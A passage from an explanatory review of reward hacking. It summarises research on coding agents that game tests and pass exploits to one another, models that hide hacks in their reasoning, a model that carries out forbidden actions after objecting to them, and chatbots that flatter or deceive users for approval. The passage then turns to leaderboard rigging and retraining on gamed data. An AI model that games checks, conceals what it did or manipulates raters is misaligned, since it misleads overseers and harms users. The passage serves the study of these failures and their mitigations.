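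A second Anthropic experiment, from August 2026, found a narrower effect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude, called Hacker Opus, on the worst environments they could find. It cheated and gamed benchmarks in dozens of ways, but on tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it. The researchers could get it to do such things only by telling it in the prompt that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

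The two experiments used different models and environments, so we can't tell which difference narrowed the effect. The later result is reassuring about ordinary conversation but less so about agents, because much of their work involves tests, scores and other things that look like grading.

### Exploits that pass between coding agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and reuse one another's code, which gives exploits another way to spread. Hu and colleagues used two models that had learned to cheat as sources. They gave a clean model several passing solutions from one source at a time as references, then had it write its own code for a different task. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary check and failed the strict one.

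| Clean model | 3 references | 5 references | 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

These are the shares of hacked submissions when the source, a Qwen model with only 14 billion parameters, used the configuration-file trick. A small open model therefore led much stronger ones to cheat. The trick of ending the test early spread less, reaching at most 28% for any model. Hu and colleagues note that a configuration file looks like reusable test equipment, while a bare command to exit looks unrelated to the task, so some of the copying may be carelessness. Most of the smaller models hardly copied either trick, but a low rate isn't always a sign of good behaviour, since perhaps they couldn't recognise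 the trick or make it work.

The researchers also tested chains, in which each clean agent learned from the passing submissions of the one before. A short calculation shows when an exploit should grow along such a chain. Let x be the share of hacks among passing submissions, and suppose it is small. An agent that sees k references meets a hacked one with probability of about kx. If it then adopts the hack with probability θ, hacks make up about kxθ of its attempts. If attempts without hacked references pass with probability u, the new share of hacks among passing submissions is about kθx/u, so each step multiplies the share by

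growth factor ≈ kθ / u

With five references and an adoption rate of 10%, the factor is 0.6 when honest attempts pass 80% of the time, so the exploit dies out, and 2.5 when they pass 20% of the time, so it spreads. The experiments had the same pattern. Genuine solutions generally diluted the hacks over the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks, hacking persisted in several chains after the original source had left, and it grew substantially with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Justifications written into the code also became more common and more persuasive along these chains.

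An agent that assigns work can favour cheating agents because they pass more checks, even if it never cheats itself. Having the coder or a second agent review the code reduced the number of hacks that got through, but the second agent sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

### Do models come to seek reward itself?

A model that ends the test program early may only be repeating a trick that worked, or it may have learned a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. These explanations are hard to tell apart on familiar tasks, but they predict different behaviour. A model that has only learned the trick should stop cheating where the trick doesn't apply, while one that has learned the general strategy should look for new tricks and change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change.

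Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested the second prediction. Their method works as follows.

1. They choose two ways of writing code that exclude each other, such as list comprehensions and for-loops in the language Python.
2. They train one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks which imply that graders reward comprehensions while users prefer loops.
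3. They train a second copy on documents that imply the reverse.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each uses comprehensions.

The *grader gap* is the first copy's rate minus the second's. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Giving the grader and the user opposite preferences rules out a simpler explanation, that the model assumes the user shares the grader's preferences.

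Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise from early to late stages, while gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed small and comparatively flat. The late model's honesty also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and was then given a task it couldn't complete without that tool.

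To check the measure, they applied it to models whose tendency to hack was already known. The gap was 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned hacking less thoroughly. These results support the measure, but they also show that an unmodified model can have a sizeable gap.

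The o3 result comes from one training run without the safety training that a released model would get. It also doesn't show the model's ultimate goal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader, whether it values approval for its own sake or seeks approval to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

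There is a theoretical reason to expect reward-seeking to grow. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training favours it, because a general strategy can earn reward in every environment while a local trick earns it in only one. An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose that at first a model uses a local trick 10,000 times as often as general reward-seeking. Each round of training in an environment multiplies the weight of both by e, but the local trick gains nothing from rounds elsewhere. With 12 rounds in total, the balance depends on how many environments share them:

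| Environments | Rounds in each | Reward-seeking relative to the local trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 1 | 6.0 |

The example assumes that what the model learns about seeking reward in one environment carries over fully to the others. If only a little carries over, training favors tricks specific to each environment.

Some of the evidence better fits the idea that models learn local tricks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After training on some of these exploits, Qwen models became much better at finding others only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack, while GPT-OSS models improved with or without that request. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles, all four models tested took a shortcut through a hazard whether or not a supervisor was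 present, although the prompt hadn't explained the supervisor's role. Højmark and colleagues themselves say that a model can hack out of narrow habit, for example by always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward.

Neither account explains the hacking in every model. Local habits seem enough to explain much of it in smaller models, but the o3 experiment and Hacker Opus are hard to explain without some sensitivity to grading itself. The theory suggests that this sensitivity will increase as developers train models on more kinds of tasks.

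### Repairing the environments

The most direct remedy is to remove exploits before training can reward them. Developers can run tests in a separate process, put test files out of the agent's reach, add test inputs that the agent never sees and delete tasks that have no honest solution. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts past incidents into eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks. These flaws are the basis for the paper's checklist for designers and for BenchJack, which directs coding agents to search a benchmark for ways to cheat.

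Fixing flaws in training environments works regardless of the model's motives, because an exploit that earns no reward is not reinforced. But developers can fix only the flaws that someone has found. If they fix 99 environments out of 100, a model can still learn to exploit the last one, and a model that seeks reward in general has a reason to look for it. Fixes also don't undo habits the model has already learned.

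### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

A developer who can't find every flaw can try to limit what a model learns from exploiting those that remain. Simply telling the model not to cheat works poorly. Hu and colleagues trained models under five prompts that ranged from requesting hacks to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but didn't prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised the hacks. One model could still identify the tricks as reward hacks, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. Finished models can behave similarly. The Decoder reports that in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out.

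MacDiarmid and colleagues instead used *inoculation prompts*, which told the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. According to the Decoder's account of the study, prompts that encouraged hacking greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings increased it. The proposed explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating against instructions learns that it breaks rules, and then breaks others, whereas a model that is allowed to cheat does not learn this. Anthropic says it already uses the technique.

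Permitting hacks in the training prompt is meant to keep misbehaviour from spreading, not to stop the hacks themselves. The model is still rewarded for hacking, so it may get better at it and have fewer chances to learn the honest solution. The method also depends on the model treating the permission as specific to the training prompt. If it concludes that hacking is generally acceptable, it could also hack in ordinary use.

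Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when a habit stays tied to the prompt under which a model learned it. They measured *narrowness*, the rate of a behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. A model that hacks 60% of the time under its training prompt and 40% under others has a narrowness of 20 points. They trained 120 models on four behaviours, including reward hacking. Habits stayed narrower when the training prompt put the model in a state further from its *default persona*, the helpful assistant it acts as without special instructions. The correlation between this distance and narrowness was 0.72 for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 0.59 for a Llama model with 8 billion.

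They also changed this distance directly. They first trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt just as it would by default. When it then learned to hack, the gap between its hacking rates under the prompt used in training and under other prompts fell from 18.5 points to −0.1. This suggests that a permission prompt should contain a habit best when it moves the model well away from its default persona, and that the protection could weaken over several stages of training, because earlier training under the default prompt made later habits spread further.

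### Regularising across prompts

Zhao and colleagues also propose *persona-preserving regularization*, a more direct way to contain a habit. The usual KL penalty limits how far a model's answers move on the tasks it is training on, so it restrains useful learning along with gaming. Their penalty instead preserves a reference persona while the model learns in the training context. In reinforcement learning, it cut hacking from 42–55%, depending on the prompt, to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept the accuracy gained from training.

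That is a much larger reduction than prohibitions achieved in Hu and colleagues' experiments, though the two studies used different models and tasks. The method also needs a reference persona that doesn't already cheat, because the penalty would preserve its bad habits as well as its good ones. It is not yet known whether the method works for large agents trained in thousands of flawed environments.

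Two other proposals try to shape the motive that training strengthens. One, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, accepts that flawed training will probably teach the model some bad motive, and suggests giving it a relatively harmless form of reward-seeking for training to strengthen instead. This could prevent worse motives, such as a desire for long-term power, but it means deliberately adding a trait that other developers are trying to remove.

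OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness into its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of reward hacking. The 44 benchmarks also cover deception, flattery and health advice, so the total doesn't show how much less the model would cheat when it could easily earn reward by exploiting a flawed test.

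## Influencing the people whose feedback sets the reward

Most of the reward models discussed so far predicted people's preferences incorrectly. In the refund example, however, the reward model predicted the ratings correctly, but the false promise had distorted them. Customers rated the promise highly because they hadn't yet checked their bank accounts. Improving the reward model would only make it predict these misplaced ratings more accurately.

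### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns when its reward is its users' approval. They started with a safety-trained, 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and the researchers then trained it on the conversations that had received a clear thumbs up or thumbs down.

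Within a few rounds, the chatbot found harmful ways to please users. It encouraged those who wanted to take drugs and agreed with extreme political opinions. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the risks, because in the simulation people who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. When a booking failed, it sometimes claimed success or tried to talk the user out of the trip ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?").

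The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and it behaved well with nearly everyone else.

Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Sound advice gets a thumbs up from 70% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement gets a thumbs up from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. Average approval is 69.2% if a model gives everyone sound advice, 11.6% if it encourages everyone, and 70.4% if it encourages only the vulnerable users and gives everyone else sound advice. The model therefore gets the most approval by targeting vulnerable users, but this is only 1.2 percentage points more than it gets by giving everyone sound advice, so a developer who watches average approval would hardly notice.

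Standard tests of flattery and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, because the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model. Mixing safety data into the training improved some test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, however, this stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned the subtler tactic of discouraging the trip instead.

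Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and they describe the setting about trying something harmful as unrealistic. Their experiments also had no real users. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions. Paid annotators are harder to target individually because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer.

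### A flattering update to ChatGPT

About half a year later, a similar problem reached the public. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

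The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.4 lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 0.8 higher on user ratings. If user ratings carry 20% of the weight, the flattering reply scores 0.16 lower overall. If they carry 40%, it scores 0.08 higher. A modest change in weight can therefore reverse which reply gets the higher reward, even though neither signal has changed.

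Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem.

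OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. The episode also doesn't show that the chatbot changed what people wanted, since many people may already like agreement. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

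### A learner that can choose its own reward

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, had already analysed the underlying problem mathematically for an agent that learns its reward while trying to maximise it. In their example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Success as a banker brings a reward of 10 and success as a doctor only 1, because banking rewards are easier to get.

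Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10, so the child asks her. This isn't really learning, since the child picks the reward by picking the parent. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother:

| Action | Value if banking is right | Value if medicine is right | Answer | Reward received |
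|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better whichever career is right, but the child still asks the mother. A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change the reward it should expect to learn. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to this kind of certain loss after a suitable relabelling of its rewards.

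The agent may also avoid learning. In a simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the agent never asked them. While it remained undecided, it counted each career as half right, so it pursued the banker's money and calculated its reward as 4.9. By the correct standard, its reward was −0.1, and it could have earned 0.9.

An agent can still game a reward-learning process even if it can't shift the *expected* reward. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. It still has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable, but it now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

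The stronger requirement is that the process be *uninfluenceable*. The right reward must depend only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter:

P(reward | observations) = sum over possible worlds of P(reward | world) × P(world | observations)

The agent's actions can affect what it observes, and so which world it thinks it is in, but not which reward is right in each world. The child's process meets this condition if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

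A thumbs up given after a conversation fails the test, because the conversation influences it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest using a counterfactual instead, such as the reward people would have written down an hour later if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still influence what they actually write, but gains nothing by doing so. Working out what they would have written is difficult. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so preventing rigging can conflict with letting people correct mistakes.

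### When the preferences themselves change

A system can change what people want, so even a perfect record of their preferences may not determine what it should do. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a recommendation system that can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates conspiracy content at −100 before the system changes him and +100 afterwards. If other content scores 0, the system's total reward from recommending conspiracy content is zero after two recommendations and positive from the third onwards. Bob's ratings are sincere throughout, but he would have objected to the plan before the system changed him.

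Using only a person's initial preferences also causes problems. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one even if he began to change his mind. Retraining might not help, because Bob would repeat the preference the system had reinforced. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that acted on his initial preference would make him miserable.

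Longer-term feedback, which OpenAI promised to use, only partly solves the problem. It can expose clickbait, which attracts clicks today but reduces trust later. But a system that plans further ahead also has more time to gain reward from changing people. In Bob's case, the plan yields a reward only after two recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals permits influence only if the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system, under every set of preferences he might come to hold. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition, because the original Bob and the conspiracy theorist disagree.

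### Raters who exaggerate

Raters can also influence the system on purpose. Someone who skips songs to train her own recommendations mainly affects herself. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how far ahead she must plan for this to work. When many people's ratings train one shared model, each rater has a reason to shift it towards her own view.

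There is some evidence that people change their answers when they believe the answers will train an AI system. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people did this, and some overrode their own judgement to teach the system norms they favoured.

Suppose three raters decide how formal a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 3, 4 and 8. If the developer averages their reports, honest reports give 5, but the third rater can raise the result to 5.67 by reporting 10. The others can respond by exaggerating in the opposite direction, until no rater can gain by changing only their own report. In the table, dissatisfaction is the sum of the squared distances between the result and the score each rater wants.

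| Rule and behaviour | Reports | Result | Total dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, everyone honest | 3, 4, 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Mean, third rater exaggerates | 3, 4, 10 | 5.67 | 15.3 |
| Mean, everyone exaggerates | 0, 2, 10 | 4 | 17 |
| Median, everyone honest | 3, 4, 8 | 4 | 17 |

Under the median, the third rater gains nothing by reporting 10, because the middle report is still 4. She could change the result only by reporting less than 4, which would make it worse for her. A rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting is *strategyproof*. With honest raters, however, the median does worse here than the mean. It does only as well with truthful reports as the mean does when everyone exaggerates. If only one rater exaggerates, the mean is still better.

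### The price of making honesty safe

Real feedback covers many qualities at once, which gives raters more room to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, one who cares only about accuracy and one who cares only about warmth. Reply A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while reply B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. The developer adds up the raters' values, so A wins by 1 to 0.75.

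The first rater can change this by pretending to dislike warmth as much as she likes accuracy. Reply A then appears worth 0 to her and 0.5 to the other rater, so B wins 0.75 to 0.5. Her own satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under an existing method for combining preferences, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad.

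But they also prove that with k raters, any fully strategyproof method can in the worst case deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction. With 100 raters, that is 1%. More data can't remove this limit. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. It implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater and ignore everyone else, or always choose between the same two options, even when both are bad.

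This limit concerns the worst case over all possible problems, so Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a better compromise in a narrower class. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate separately how much each rater values each quality.
2. Put a margin of uncertainty around each estimate.
3. Take the median across raters for each quality.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

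The method assumes that the developer can adjust each quality independently of the others. It is only *approximately* strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can shift the median and leave a small gain from lying. With d qualities and n comparisons from each rater, that gain is at most of order √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover the possible policies well. The loss compared with the best policy is at most of order

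√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first term comes from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from estimation errors, and it grows with the number of raters unless each rater also provides more comparisons. Ignoring constants and differences in coverage, the two terms are equal when n = k³, which means 27 comparisons each for three raters but a million each for 100. These are upper limits, so the method may need less data in practice, but they show why a developer with thousands of occasional raters can't easily adopt it.

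### Gaming public leaderboards

Public leaderboards pool people's preferences too. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. A high rank brings publicity and customers, so developers have a reason to game the leaderboard.

Developers can raise their leaderboard scores without influencing voters. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

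To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Each identical copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, a developer who submitted 27 identical copies could expect the best to score about 20 points too high by luck alone. This is the regressional failure described earlier, except that the developer causes it deliberately.

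Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They also couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they don't know how much Meta gained. They mainly propose publishing every score permanently and limiting the number of private tests, but developers could still tailor models to the site's voters. In another of their experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

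False votes are a more direct method. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated in simulations that roughly a thousand votes could change a leading model's rank. It also showed that keeping models anonymous gives limited protection, because their writing styles are recognisable. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds of new votes could be enough to change a model's rank, even with about 1.7 million votes already recorded. One reason is that the scores depend on one another, so a vote between two models can also affect the rank of a third.

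These results come from simulations and past votes. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempts to manipulate its rankings. They already limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users, and they were adding logins and more bot checks. But a few votes can matter even when everyone is honest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a few could change the top ranks on several leaderboards, including ones for web design and search.

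*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) connects these weaknesses to an old voting rule, the Borda count, in which an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose three voters prefer model A to model B and two prefer B to A, so A leads. A developer then enters model C. The first three voters rank the models A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A has 6 points and B has 7, so B takes the lead although nobody changed their mind about A and B. *Leaderboard Hacking* finds that strategic entries, strategic votes and prompts chosen to suit a model can each raise that model's rank, and proposes a defence against each.

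### When developers influence raters

Developers also influence raters when they write instructions and choose questions, and this can make the feedback more useful. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that a reward model has to rely on an assumption about how people turn their values into choices. Someone comparing two clips of a delivery vehicle might prefer the one where it collects more points, or the one where it makes better decisions, even if those decisions haven't earned points yet. If the algorithm assumes the first standard and the rater uses the second, it will misinterpret honest answers.

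The researchers taught participants a simple delivery game and its scoring, then tried to move them towards one standard or the other. Showing people the relevant numbers for each clip shifted their choices towards the intended standard in both cases, with about 40 people per group. Training did the same, with ten people per group. But when people trained on one game and then rated another, only the points standard carried over. Changing the question alone had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" significantly shifted choices towards points, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly shift them towards good decisions.

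In most cases the reward learned from the new choices also led to better play. However, people trained to count points followed that standard more closely, but the algorithm learned a worse reward from their choices. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to encourage one standard significantly shifted choices towards another.

This influence is easier to justify than a chatbot's flattery because it aims to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. The experiment could check the result against a known scoring system that the participants had learned. A developer who asks people to rate advice or political answers has no such standard, and so has more difficulty telling whether new instructions have clarified the raters' views or replaced them.

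It also matters who benefits from influencing a rater. A chatbot that flatters its rater raises its own reward, whereas a neutral question need not favour any answer. But developers aren't always neutral, and a company could train raters to prefer replies that discourage customers from cancelling a subscription. The raters' choices might become more consistent and easier for a reward model to predict, but that wouldn't show whether the replies served the customers.

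## What retraining on gamed data does to the signal

When a measure stops working, the usual remedy is to retrain on recent data, but those data include people's responses to the old rule. A lender that retrains on last year's customers learns partly about their finances and partly about how they tried to score well under last year's formula. Retraining can correct a rule, but it can also make the rule cycle without settling or teach it to reward the exploit.

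### How unequal gaming drowns out quality

Suppose each person's score is

score = quality + s × gaming ability

where s is the stakes, meaning how much people gain from a higher score. Quality has a standard deviation of 1. Gaming ability has a standard deviation of 0.5 and is unrelated to quality. The variances of unrelated quantities add up, so the score's variance is 1 + 0.25s², and quality's share of it is 1/(1 + 0.25s²). The last column of the table assumes that both follow bell curves.

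| Stakes (s) | Share of variance due to quality | Chance that the higher scorer of two people is really better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 65% |

As with the lender's credit limits, equal gaming ability would raise every score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. When gaming ability is unequal, retraining on the score alone can't separate quality from gaming. At s = 2, the principal does best by counting half of each point above the average as quality, which is right on average but often wrong about individuals.

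In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) analyse this problem when people choose how much to game. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about what they would do if nobody were judging them. One user of a measure can also make it less informative for another. Suppose a lender's use of a credit score creates stakes of 1, and landlords' use of the same score then raises the stakes to 2. Quality's share falls from 0.8 to 0.5 for the lender as well as the landlords.

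Gaming can have larger effects than the loss of information. Reynaert and Sallee studied carmakers that gamed their carbon emission ratings in the European Union. The gaming made the ratings less informative, but it also made compliance cheaper, and carmakers passed some of the savings on to buyers. In most of their simulations, buyers gained more from lower prices than they lost from misleading ratings. This result covers only the effect on buyers, though, and the policy's purpose was to reduce emissions.

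### Rules that change their own data

A principal who gives a gamed score less weight also reduces the reward for gaming it, so people game it less and the next batch of data looks better. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such feedback in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes what it is meant to predict. Gaming is only one cause. For example, if a bank charges a borrower more interest because it expects a default, the higher interest makes default more likely.

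Suppose a bank predicts that θ% of a group will default and sets its interest rate accordingly. If it predicted no defaults, 1% would default, and each percentage point in the prediction adds ε points to the true rate. After each round, the bank adopts the rate it has just observed as its new prediction:

θ' = 1 + εθ

With ε = 0.5 and a first prediction of 0%, the later predictions are 1%, 1.5%, 1.75% and 1.875%, eventually settling at 2%. The bank is then right, because predicting 2% leads to a default rate of 2%. Half of these defaults happen only because of the prediction, but checking its accuracy on new data would not reveal this. With ε = 1.5, the predictions are 1%, 2.5%, 4.75% and 8.1%, and keep growing until the example no longer makes sense. Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by ε, so the predictions diverge whenever ε is above 1.

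The general condition for convergence uses three quantities:

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data. It limits how far the data points move, on average, for each unit of change in the rule.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss, the error that training minimises, changes when the rule or the data change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the data point firmly to one best rule.

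Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining multiplies the distance from the resting point by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore converges if

ε < γ/β

In the bank example β equals γ, so the condition is ε < 1. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), most earlier research on convergence relies on limiting the data's sensitivity. Without such a limit, retraining may never settle. For example, if a traffic app predicts a clear road, drivers fill it, and if the app predicts a jam, they stay away. Each retraining then reverses the prediction.

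Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender using real credit data on 18,357 people. The simulated applicants could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when these features were hard to change, but not when they were easy to change. A method that adjusts the rule by one small step per round sometimes settled even though no case met the theoretical condition for it to do so, so the theory can be too pessimistic. But the simulation gave every applicant the same ability to game the rule, so it leaves out the loss of information described above.

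### A stable rule may not be the best one

A rule is *stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same rule again. The *best* rule has the lowest error once people have responded to it. In the bank example, the stable rule is also the best one, but the two often differ because retraining treats the current data as fixed.

Return to the gamed score, and suppose the stakes are twice the weight w that the principal gives it. Retraining sets the new weight equal to quality's share of the variance, which is now

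w' = 1/(1 + w²)

Retraining from a starting weight of 1 gives weights of 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles at 0.68. The mean squared error is then 0.32, compared with 1 for ignoring the score. A principal who commits to a weight of 0.59 lowers the error to 0.29. Like the lender with the robust rule, she then has to resist retraining, which would raise the weight to 0.74.

Frankel and Kartik, who draw this contrast in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), also suggest reducing the weight on easily manipulated measures the most. A credit score, for instance, should rely relatively more on the length of someone's credit history and less on how much of their available credit they use.

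When predictions are self-fulfilling, the best rule can instead be more extreme than the stable one. In a version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, two equally large groups of borrowers would have default rates of 70% and 30% if the bank treated them alike. Each group's true rate shifts by a fifth of the difference between the bank's prediction and 50%. The stable rule predicts 75% and 25%, which match the resulting true rates. The rule with the lowest squared error predicts 83% and 17%, which moves the true rates to about 77% and 23%. These predictions are exaggerated, but they make individual outcomes easier to predict by moving the true rates further from 50%. A bank that cared only about accuracy would therefore push risky borrowers further towards default.

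Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable rule and a best rule are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This guarantees that the two are close only if L and ε are small. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the stable rule can be the worst one available. Suppose a publisher can write up to ten articles a week about a topic, and readers' interest is 0.8 times the number of articles. Profit is interest times articles, minus half the square of the number of articles. If the publisher treats current interest as fixed, the most profitable number of articles equals that interest, so coverage shrinks by a fifth each round, toward zero. But because interest depends on coverage, profit is actually 0.3 times the square of the number of articles, so zero is the worst choice and ten is the best.

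### Retraining in circles

If people respond more strongly, with stakes six times the weight instead of twice, retraining on the gamed score never settles and ends up alternating between weights of 0.87 and 0.13. At 0.87, gaming distorts the score so much that the next retraining cuts the weight to 0.13. Few people then bother to game the score, so it looks reliable again and retraining raises the weight back to 0.87. At that weight, the mean squared error is 5.2, about five times what it would be if the principal ignored the score.

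Björkegren and colleagues found a similar cycle when they simulated retraining before their experiment in Kenya. Their simulated decisions used three behaviours. The first was by far the best predictor and also the easiest to manipulate. When each retraining used only data from the previous round, the rule kept switching between high and low weights on the first behaviour. Using data from all earlier rounds worked better, but slowly:

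| Rule | Mean squared error after people respond |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3,961 |
| After 1 retraining | 626 |
| After 2 retrainings | 8.4 |
| After 3 retrainings | 4.4 |
| After 100 retrainings | 2.1 |
| After 1,000 retrainings | 1.96 |
| Strategy-robust rule | 1.94 |

The first retraining mostly shifted the opportunity for gaming from one behaviour to two others. It cut the weight on the first behaviour from 3.04 to 0.06, but changed the weight on the second from 0.06 to 2.09 and on the third from 0.12 to −1.68. Giving everyone the same decision would have produced an error of only about 10.

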